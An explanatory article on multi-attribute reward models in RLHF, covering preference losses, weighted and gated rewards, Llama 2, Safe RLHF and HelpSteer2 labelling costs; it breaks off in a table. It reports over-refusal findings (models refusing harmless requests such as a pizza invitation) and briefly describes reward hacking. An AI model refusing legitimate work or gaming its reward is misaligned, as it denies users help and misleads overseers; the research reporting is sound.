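# Multi-attribute reward models and how many behaviours alignment data must cover

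## Preference labels, reward models and what one score hides

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on human judgements about which answers are better, then use its scores to train the language model. Most reward models give each answer a single score. A multi-attribute reward model gives one score for each attribute of the answer, such as correctness or tone. Separate scores distinguish qualities that a single score combines, but they require human ratings, which cost money, so whoever collects the data has to decide how many attributes are worth labelling.

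### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which makes it fluent but not much of an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual remedy. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, train a reward model on human preferences, and then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning. In this last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model is then called the "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for whatever picks the actions.

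Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one a rater prefers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating these labels like the correct answers in a mathematics dataset. Raters work under instructions and time pressure, their culture influences their judgements, and two reasonable raters may disagree.

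To turn such choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The training objective, in the notation of Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, is to make this quantity small, averaged over all the pairs:

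$$L_{BT}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. The reward model gives answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that the rater prefers $y_c$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

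The formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so adding 100 points to every answer's score doesn't change the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences, and the resulting model as a proxy rather than an absolute measure.

A multi-attribute reward model usually trains on a different kind of label. Raters score each answer by itself, on a fixed scale, once per attribute, and the model has to reproduce those numbers. The regression loss for one answer is

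$$L_{reg}(\psi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(R_{\psi,k}(x, y) - s_k\big)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of attributes, $s_k$ is the raters' score on attribute $k$, $R_{\psi,k}(x,y)$ is the model's prediction of that score, and $\psi$ again stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training minimises the average over all rated answers. Predicting 3 for helpfulness where the raters gave 4 adds 1 to the loss, and predicting 2 adds 4.

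Preference labels and ratings each lose some information. A bare "A is better" label doesn't record how much better A is. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) points out that training may therefore penalise a good answer that narrowly lost in the same way as a terrible one. Ratings can miss small differences between answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) give the example of two answers that both earn a 3 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, even though a rater who saw them together would still pick one.

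Once the reward model exists, the policy trains against it. A common objective is to maximise, on average over prompts,

$$r_\theta(x, y) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\big)$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the policy with its adjustable numbers $\phi$, $y$ is an answer it wrote, and $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have drifted from the frozen copy's, and $\lambda$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy. With enough training pressure the policy's score can go on rising while its answers get no better, or get worse, a failure that researchers term reward hacking.

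The formula has room for one reward per answer. A developer with four attribute scores must at some point merge them.

### Four attributes and one awkward prompt

Four attributes will serve as running examples. Helpfulness, taken narrowly, is how fully an answer delivers what the user asked for. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A rater who sees a single answer can judge only whether the stated confidence fits the evidence. Tone is the manner of the answer, scored here from cold to warm. Appropriate refusal is whether the answer declines everything it should and nothing else.

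The word "appropriate" matters there because if raters scored plain refusal, a positive weight would reward the policy for refusing everything. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) make it a design rule that a higher score should always mean more of one well-defined behaviour, so they score excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback as two separate items.

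On many prompts, responses that score higher on one of the four attributes also score higher on the others. But a response can score high on one and low on another when the prompt is something like "I've had a cough for three weeks and found my sister's leftover antibiotics. How many a day should I take?"

Suppose answer A is friendly, names a daily dose and promises that the cough will be gone within a week. Answer B is curt. It explains that antibiotics do nothing for most coughs, though this one might be an exception. It declines to name a dose for an unidentified drug and tells the user to see a doctor. A rater scores each answer from 0 to 4.

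| Attribute | Answer A | Answer B | Weights of a companion app | Weights of a health service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Calibration | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Tone | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Appropriate refusal | 0 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The standard way to merge the scores is a weighted sum, also called scalarisation. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes it as $\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)$, where $r_k$ is the score on attribute $k$ and the weights $w_k$ are never negative and add up to 1. Under the companion app's weights, A gets 1.6 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0 = 2.7 and B gets 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.2, so A wins. Under the health service's weights, A gets 1.8 and B gets 2.8, so B wins. The attribute scores are the same in both cases, but policies trained on these two merged rewards would move in opposite directions on this prompt.

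It therefore matters a good deal who sets the weights. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that merging objectives early leaves the decision to engineers. The engineers have to guess both what the affected people want and how changing a weight will change behaviour, since doubling a weight need not double the outcome. A merged score also explains very little. If a robot smashes a vase, a single-score system can show only that swerving would have meant "a 3.451 reduction in value". With separate objectives, an engineer could see that swerving would have spared the vase but brought a 0.5% higher chance of bumping into the dog, and could then dispute either the estimate or the priority.

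A weighted sum also cannot represent some preferences. Many people would hold that no amount of warmth makes up for dangerous medical advice, which requires a threshold for safety. A weighted sum has no thresholds, so if tone has any positive weight, enough extra warmth can offset a little more danger, within the limits of the rating scale.

### Why the reason for a choice is lost

Now take away the table and keep only the label "A is better". What could a developer work out about the rater's priorities?

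A leads by 2 points on helpfulness and on tone, and trails by 3 on calibration and on appropriate refusal. It therefore wins whenever

$$2(w_{help} + w_{tone}) > 3(w_{cal} + w_{refuse})$$

and, since the weights add up to 1, this means whenever helpfulness and tone together carry more than 60% of the weight. A rater who cares about nothing except getting the dose satisfies that condition. So does one who ignores the content and likes the friendly manner, and so does every mixture of the two. All of them produce the same label.

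Geometrically, a comparison restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, calculate how many bits of information such comparisons give a robot that learns a weighted-sum reward. A comparison that eliminates half of the remaining possibilities gives one bit. In the antibiotics example, if all weightings start out equally likely, about 35% of them favour A. The label "A is better" then gives 1.5 bits, and "B is better" would have given 0.6. The expected information before the rater answers is 0.94 bits. A learner that picks its own comparisons can never expect more than one bit from each, while the bits it needs for an accurate set of weights grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. All of this assumes that raters never make mistakes.

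More comparisons narrow the range of possible weights, provided that the pairs differ in the right ways. If the warmer answer in every pair is also more helpful by the same margin, no number of labels will show which quality the raters were rewarding. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that the single-number explanation is underdetermined outside the coverage of the data. This becomes a problem if the policy later produces one answer that is warmer and another that is more helpful, because the reward model's ranking of them will then depend on an accident of training.

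*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. This hurts calibration because the resulting label looks the same as one from a labeller who checked the facts.

One remedy is to ask raters the reason for their choice. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) does this when teaching a car a driving style. After each comparison, the user also names the feature most responsible for the choice, such as speed or distance from other cars. For answer A above, naming "tone" would count heavily against the weightings in which helpfulness decided the choice. The method requires a second judgement from the rater, and it assumes that people know why they chose.

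Raters may not have a settled reason for their choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses the term "constructed preferences" for evaluations that people form on the spot from whichever criteria are salient, so one rater can weight an answer's qualities differently on two occasions and give it different scores. Weights also differ between raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that ordinary Bradley-Terry training combines all this unrecorded variation using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an answer by how often it would beat the alternatives. Suppose three raters mildly prefer answer A for its tone, and two reject it because the dose it gives alarms them. The model gives A the higher score because the labels favour it 3 to 2 and don't record how strongly the two objected. Training therefore merges raters' priorities in some way even if the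 developer never specifies any weights.

### Three meanings of "number of dimensions"

Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on the subject, lists some of what a single reward compresses, including helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length, taste, the rater's psychology and even the layout of the rating screen. Researchers use the phrase "the number of dimensions in human preferences" for at least three different quantities, so the number of items on such a list can't simply be treated as the number of dimensions.

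**Scored attributes** are the questions on the rater's form, and the table above lists four. The form's designer chooses the number, so it would still be four if every answer in the dataset were equally warm.

**Differing features** are the ways in which the answers in the data vary. They can be far fewer than the scored attributes. Gaebler and colleagues turned a long statement of principles for the AI model Claude into 329 separately scored items, then cut the active set to 89 because many items described behaviour that rarely or never arose on their prompts. Answers also differ in length and formatting, even when the rating form doesn't ask about them. Labels can carry information about a feature (a measurable preference) only if it differs between answers, and even then the feature may not help predict which answer raters choose (an expressed preference).

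**Independent directions** are what remains after discounting for overlap. If helpfulness and correctness scores nearly always move together, the second adds little to the first. A common way to count, the participation ratio, is easy to state when every pair of attributes has the same correlation $\rho$. The effective number of dimensions among $K$ attributes is then

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho^2}$$

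Five attributes count as five when the correlation $\rho$ is 0, but as about 1.7 when $\rho = 0.7$. Ten attributes with that same correlation count as about 1.85, and adding more never raises the count much above two.

A low count of independent directions is weaker evidence for a short rating form than it looks. The correlations between attributes describe the answers collected, and policy training can break them by finding answers that are warm but useless. The count also depends on how much attributes vary rather than how much they matter. Appropriate refusal barely varies in a dataset of ordinary requests, so it adds almost nothing to the count, but one wrong decision about whether to refuse may do more harm than many clumsy sentences.

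### The budget question

Let $N$ be the number of individual ratings that a project can afford. Then

$$N = \text{prompts} \times \text{answers per prompt} \times \text{raters per answer} \times \text{attributes}$$

With 24,000 ratings, two answers per prompt and three raters for each answer, a project can cover 4,000 prompts if it scores one attribute, but only 1,000 if it scores four. Using one rater instead of three would raise that to 3,000, but the project could then not tell a rater's quirk from a real difference between answers. This calculation somewhat overstates the loss of coverage, since a rater who has already read an answer can score a second attribute faster than the first. The actual loss from scoring five attributes would have to be measured.

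Research on annotation in general gives no single rule for dividing ratings between more items and more ratings per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) favours spreading a fixed budget over more items when the aim is broad coverage, because a second label on the same item adds less than the first. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) concludes that the better split depends on the metric when testing which of two models agrees better with human judgement. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that the required budget rises when the analysis accounts for individual raters' habits across items.

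Attributes also differ in how many prompts they need. A developer can learn something about tone from almost any prompt, but can learn about appropriate refusal only from prompts where refusing is a serious option. If one prompt in twenty is like that, the 1,000-prompt project has 50 prompts for learning about refusal. Scoring refusal on the other 950 takes 5,700 of the 24,000 ratings, nearly all of which record that there was nothing to refuse.

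## Two attributes: helpfulness, harmlessness and when to refuse

A reward model learns little about when to refuse from ordinary prompts, so developers have usually added a second attribute, harmlessness, and a second set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers. They then have to decide how much data to collect for each attribute and which score should count when the two conflict.

### One reward model for both

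*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected comparison data for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers held conversations with a language model and chose between two answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they red-teamed the model (tried to make it misbehave) and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Each comparison has a label for only one of the attributes, and Anthropic used all of them to train a reward model with a single output.

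The team held the training set at 42,000 comparisons and varied the harmlessness share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Reward models trained on one attribute alone did much worse than chance on the other. On a red-team prompt the more helpful answer is often the more harmful one, so a model that has learned only to reward help will tend to pick the wrong answer. For the larger models, accuracy averaged over the two attributes rose steeply once the mix contained some of each, then stayed fairly flat, so the exact split mattered little. The first few thousand comparisons on a neglected attribute raised average accuracy far more than the last few thousand on the other.

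Larger reward models were also less sensitive to how errors were weighted. When the team raised the weight on harmlessness errors from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but by only 1.5% in a model with 52 billion.

A reward model that ranks pairs well can still produce a bad policy. Early in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected the harmlessness data. Because workers always continued from the more harmful answer, the dataset contained few thoughtful responses to harmful requests. A flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good harmlessness score, and refusing is much easier to learn than being useful. The team partly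 fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also advised others to have raters pick the best answer instead of the worst.

### Llama 2's two reward models

For its Llama 2 models, released in July 2023, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety (*Llama 2*, 2023). Labelling the two attributes separately let Meta give raters specific instructions for each, and safety raters had to write adversarial prompts. The researchers also thought a single reward model would have a harder task, because it would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as rank the answers.

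Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 batches. Its tables of preference data don't split this total into helpfulness and safety, but an experiment described below used about 0.9 million helpfulness samples and 0.1 million safety samples, which suggests a ratio of roughly nine to one. The helpfulness reward model also trained on some safety data. Helpfulness data made up a tenth of the safety reward model's mix and was especially useful for ranking pairs in which both answers were safe.

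Specialising helped more on helpfulness than on safety. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with raters 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with them 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Meta did not include a single model trained on all the data in this evaluation, so the results can't show how much accuracy improved from using two models instead of one.

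Safety raters also recorded whether each answer was safe, which took little extra work, and using this label made a bigger difference. When Meta added a term for it to the training objective, the share of unsafe answers that the safety model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while its accuracy on comparisons rose by less than one percentage point.

During reinforcement learning, a simple rule picked one of the two scores:

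$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if prompt } x \text{ has a safety tag, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Meta tagged prompts that might draw out an unsafe answer. For all other prompts helpfulness decides, unless the safety score falls below 0.15. (Meta then rescaled the result before training on it.)

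One of Meta's examples is an answer explaining how the masterminds behind a Ponzi scheme set it up, which scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. Because 0.21 is above the threshold of 0.15, the reward is 0.98 unless the prompt has a tag, in which case it is 0.21. The tags therefore matter a great deal. In the test set, 89% of the answers that the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe answers.

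The rule also has a drawback on tagged prompts, where the helpfulness score has no effect. A careful, useful answer can outscore a bare refusal on these prompts only if the safety raters preferred such answers. Meta's guidelines favoured them, since they called for an explanation of the risks and, where possible, further information.

### What more safety data changed

Meta then tested how much safety data it needed. It kept the helpfulness data fixed at about 0.9 million samples and trained six versions of the model with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its roughly 0.1 million safety samples. The two reward models scored each version's answers to held-out prompts.

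As Meta increased the amount of safety data, the mean safety score rose substantially and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The mean helpfulness score stayed about the same, which Meta attributes to the plentiful helpfulness data it already had.

Adding safety data also led the model to refuse more legitimate requests, which the averages didn't show. Researchers at Meta noticed while using the model that versions trained with more safety data answered some questions more cautiously, so they trained a classifier to detect refusals and counted the false ones, where the model refused a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, false refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one case to eight. The team also wrote 210 borderline prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. On these,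 the rate rose from 15% to 27%, or from roughly 32 prompts to 57.

Two of Meta's examples show how this happened. In one, a user wants "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. In the other, the user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, and invites her out for a slice after work.

| Share of safety data | Roast: safety | Roast: helpfulness | Pizza: safety | Pizza: helpfulness |
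|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

For the roast, nearly all the gain in safety came between 10% and 25% of the data (about 10,000 to 25,000 samples). Quadrupling the data after that made the answer less helpful and barely any safer. The model handled the pizza invitation well until it was trained on all the data, when it declined the invitation and objected to calling pineapple on pizza "an abomination". The safety model scored that refusal above the friendly answer from the 50% version. Meta chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show what share of the data is best in general.

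The total amount of data grew with each step of the experiment, so it measures what a second attribute's data adds when the first already has plenty. This makes it limited evidence on how to divide a fixed budget, where safety labels replace helpfulness labels. Anthropic's fixed set of 42,000 comparisons does measure that tradeoff. In both cases, a modest share of data for the second attribute achieves most of the gain that such data can provide.

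The experiment also shows that the choice of prompts matters as much as the number of labels. Adding prompts written to provoke harm taught the model to refuse, but the ordinary prompts included too few harmless lookalikes to reveal that it also refused safe requests. A set of 210 prompts was enough to expose this side effect. Someone who wants to label appropriate refusal, and not just safety, also needs harmless lookalikes in the training data.

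### A limit on harm in place of a weight

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters judge the same answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The raters first marked each answer safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for each attribute.

The team also had raters give the first round's answers a single overall preference, which allows one label to be compared with two on the same material. Raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on the overall preference. The policy trained on the overall preference became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under the two-label method. The comparison does not hold rating effort constant, since two rankings and a safety check take longer than one ranking. Still, it suggests that raters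 disagree over an overall label partly because they weigh the two attributes differently.

The two sets of labels train two models. A reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a helpfulness score $r(x,y)$, and a cost model gives it a harm score $c(x,y)$. The safe and unsafe labels fix the cost model's zero point, so that harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below it. Instead of choosing weights, the developer sets a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states the resulting problem compactly. The policy should solve

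$$\max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d$$

where $\phi$ again stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's answers, and $d$ is the limit. Dai and colleagues set $d$ to 0 in their first round of training and to −3 in the next two, which required the average answer to be well on the safe side.

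Reinforcement learning can't maximise one thing "subject to" another directly, so the method turns the limit into a penalty with a movable price. The policy trains on

$$\frac{r(x,y) - \mu\, c(x,y)}{1+\mu}$$

and the multiplier $\mu$ changes as training goes on:

$$\ln \mu_{k+1} = \ln \mu_k + \alpha\, \mu_k\, (\bar{c}_k - d)$$

$k$ counts the updates, $\bar{c}_k$ is a moving average of recent costs, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier $\mu$ changes. If recent answers are more harmful than the limit allows, the bracket is positive and $\mu$ rises. If they are safer than the limit requires, $\mu$ falls and helpfulness regains weight. In the first round, $\mu$ started at 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.01. If the average cost had been 5 points over the limit, one update would have raised $\mu$ to about 1.05, while 5 points under would have lowered it to about 0.95.

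So at any moment the policy is still training on a weighted sum. With $\mu$ at 1 the two scores count equally, and with $\mu$ at 3 harm has three quarters of the weight. But the measured harm sets the weight, and an engineer only has to specify how much harm is acceptable.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters found the final model considerably more helpful than the original. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because from the second round the team also added new red-team prompts aimed at the current model's weaknesses. A more direct test of the multiplier compared it with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one attribute at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than the adjustable multiplier, as judged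 by GPT-4. This is decent evidence for adjusting the weight during training, though it comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

A weakness of the limit is that it applies to the average cost, so several very safe answers can offset a dangerous one. The original aim was for every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that address this, including one that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

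### Refusal in finer parts

All three projects labelled answers by how harmful they were. None separately labelled how good a refusal was, although one refusal can lecture the user while another apologises and points to something useful.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of response: hard refusal, soft refusal and compliance. A hard refusal is brief. A soft refusal opens with sympathy and suits cases such as a user asking about suicide. A language model checks each answer against short statements, called propositions, such as "contains judgmental language" or "provides additional content beyond a brief refusal". The kind of response determines how bad each one is. For example, threatening or insulting language is "unacceptable" in either kind of refusal, while mentioning the safety policy is only "undesired" in all three kinds of response.

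With labels like these, a developer can penalise a preachy refusal without penalising refusal itself. People write and check the rules while a model does the repetitive scoring, so adding an attribute takes much less human work than adding a question to every rater's form. But someone still has to decide which kind of response each prompt deserves, and if they wrongly choose refusal, the model learns to politely refuse a request it should answer.

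A year later OpenAI moved away from that decision. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that a yes-or-no boundary based on the user's apparent intent works badly for dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Its training method evaluates the answer instead of the request. The reward combines a safety score, which penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity, with a helpfulness score. An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, such as by offering a safe alternative or a partial answer that leaves out the actionable details. A bare refusal is safe but gets a low helpfulness score, so the model can no longer get a high reward just by refusing.

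OpenAI reports that this made models safer on dual-use prompts, made the remaining failures less severe and made answers substantially more helpful. Part of the evidence compares GPT-5 with the earlier o3, but these models differ in much besides safety training, so OpenAI's controlled experiments are better evidence. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of training research that also goes beyond bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

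### What a threshold or a product adds

A weighted sum of the warmth and safety scores lets a response make up for being unsafe by being warmer. A safety threshold prevents this, because only the safety score counts below it. Multiplying the two scores has a similar effect without a sudden cutoff, since extra warmth adds less to the total as the safety score falls, and nothing when it reaches zero.

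Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, use a product to train the model behind AI search on RedNote, a Chinese social platform. They found that a plain sum encourages the policy to collect easy points, for length for instance, at the expense of factual accuracy. Their reward is

$$R = B \times U, \qquad B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1/m}$$

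where $U$ is a weighted average of ordinary quality scores and $B$ is a gate made from $m$ essential scores $s_i$, such as factual grounding. All scores lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is a small positive number that keeps training stable when an essential score is near zero.

In the antibiotics example, with the companion app's weights, the friendly answer that named a dose scored 2.7 and the curt one that declined scored 2.2. Suppose we instead make appropriate refusal the gate, keep the app's weights for the other three attributes, and divide every score by 4. Ignoring $\delta$, the friendly answer then gets 0 × 0.75 = 0 and the curt one gets 0.75 × 0.53 = 0.40. The curt answer now wins, and making the friendly one warmer wouldn't change this because its gate score is 0.

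However, the gate weakens as the number of essential criteria grows. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05 and an answer completely fails one essential criterion but perfectly passes all the others. The answer keeps 5% of its reward if that criterion is the only essential one, but 74% if it is one of ten. Adding essential criteria therefore makes the formula behave more like the average it was meant to replace.

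Unlike weighted sums, thresholds and products also need labels that establish where "unsafe" begins. Preference pairs can't provide this because they fix only the gaps between scores. Shifting every score by the same amount leaves a weighted sum's ranking unchanged, but it would make a threshold at 0.15 meaningless and could reverse a product's ranking. In both Llama 2 and *Safe RLHF*, raters provided the extra labels by marking each answer as safe or not, and a labelling budget for thresholds or products has to include them.

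### Inside a mixed reward model

Anthropic's data is still widely used, with more than 28,000 downloads a month in October 2026, according to Tanwar and Atanasova (2026). Their paper, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, uses the data to study what happens when one reward model learns both attributes. They trained a helpful model on the helpfulness data, a harmless model on the harmlessness data and a mixed model on both. They did this for six small base models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, with three random seeds each, for a total of 54 reward models.

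The table gives the average percentage of test items on which each kind of model favoured the right answer. The first two rows come from XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution, and the third from RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

| Prompts | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model should answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| The model should refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| Dangerous requests | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |

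The first row is a recent measure of over-refusal. The mixed model wrongly favoured a refusal on about 36% of these prompts, and the harmless model on 94%. These are the preferences of small reward models, so they don't measure how often a current chatbot refuses a legitimate request. But a policy trained on such scores would have a clear incentive to refuse too much. The mixed model also erred in the other direction, doing worse than chance on dangerous requests.

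To measure the loss, Tanwar and Atanasova took every item that at least one of the two specialised models got right and counted how many the mixed model also got right. It averaged 62% on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. This standard is demanding because it compares one model with a hypothetical pair in which the right specialist always answers. The mixed model retained simple behaviours well, including refusing offensive requests. It did worst on tests with answers that look helpful but aren't.

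They then looked for a cause inside the networks. In each specialised model, they identified the 10% of neurons (the network's basic units) that were most active on the model's own kind of data. Switching these off lowered accuracy on the model's own attribute, by 12 points for harmlessness and 7 for helpfulness, and tended to raise accuracy on the other. About half of the selected neurons were the same in both models, compared with 30% for a random selection.

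These shared neurons mattered most in the mixed model. Switching them off lowered its score by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to one attribute lowered it by at most 1.2. The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the mixed one. They scored the result +1 if the two copies moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.50, against +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was close to zero, at −0.04 against +0.09.

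Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two attributes compete for the same neurons. The harmlessness results support this well, but the helpfulness results support it only weakly. The finding gives some support to Meta's decision to train two reward models, although separate models only postpone the conflict until their scores are merged. How far the finding applies to large reward models is uncertain. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was much less sensitive to the balance between the two attributes than its smallest model, so some of the interference may come from a lack of capacity.

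## HelpSteer2: what it costs to label five attributes

NVIDIA split helpfulness into parts in HelpSteer2, a dataset it released in June 2024, by having raters give every answer five scores. It published enough about the process for readers to estimate how much work each score took and how much each one added.

### How NVIDIA collected the scores

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took over 95% of the prompts in *HelpSteer2* from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. They sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly across them, and favoured the most complex prompts. They removed programming questions and non-English prompts because the raters weren't expected to handle them. They paired each prompt with two answers from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own models.

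Raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- **Helpfulness:** how useful the answer is overall.
- **Correctness:** whether it is accurate and covers everything the prompt asked for.
- **Coherence:** whether it is clear and consistent.
- **Complexity:** how advanced the language is, from a child's level to an expert's.
- **Verbosity:** how long-winded it is, given what the prompt calls for.

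Higher scores are better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but complexity and verbosity only describe the answer. The scores for a single answer can differ widely. In one example from the guidelines, an answer to a question about treating eczema attributes the condition to a tainted soul and recommends spiritual guidance. It gets 3 for coherence, 1 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness.

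Raters also recorded on the form whether the answer was safe and how confident they were about its correctness. The form had seven checkboxes for specific faults, such as contradictions.

About 1,000 raters in the United States labelled the answers through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. At least three raters scored each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. The average was 3.41 raters per answer. Scale AI had at least two people review each annotation and removed raters who often disagreed with others. For each answer, NVIDIA kept only the annotations from the three raters whose scores were closest. Finally, it dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which raters were still more than 2 points apart on helpfulness. Together, these steps removed about half of all annotations and left 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts.

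### About six ratings for every published score

NVIDIA doesn't give the total number of ratings, but we can estimate it. With three raters per answer, each giving five scores, 21,362 answers would have about 320,000 scores. If these are half of what NVIDIA collected, the total was about 640,000, and raters read and scored an answer about 128,000 times. Using the average of 3.41 raters instead of 3 raises the total to about 730,000. Neither total includes the checkboxes or other extra questions.

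The published dataset has one score per attribute for each answer, or 106,810 scores in all. On the lower estimate, each score took six individual ratings.

Some of this effort is lost if a developer wants preference pairs. When the team converted the training data into pairs by comparing helpfulness scores, they had to discard every tie. This removed nearly 30% of the roughly 10,150 pairs and left 7,221.

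The original *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used the same five attributes, but only one of its roughly 200 raters scored each answer. It started with 10,459 prompts and four answers to each, all from one model, and kept 37,120 answers. HelpSteer2 has 42% fewer answers but took about three times as many ratings.

A reward model built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.1% when trained on the larger HelpSteer dataset. The extra raters can't account for all of the improvement, because HelpSteer2 also has different prompts, and its answers come from stronger, more varied models. Both datasets have all five scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether five scores work better than one.

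### Which attributes raters agreed on

NVIDIA measured inter-rater agreement with a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two scores, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

| Attribute | Agreement at the start | After improvements | After the last filter | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 2.87 |
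| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 2.96 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 3.64 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 1.70 |
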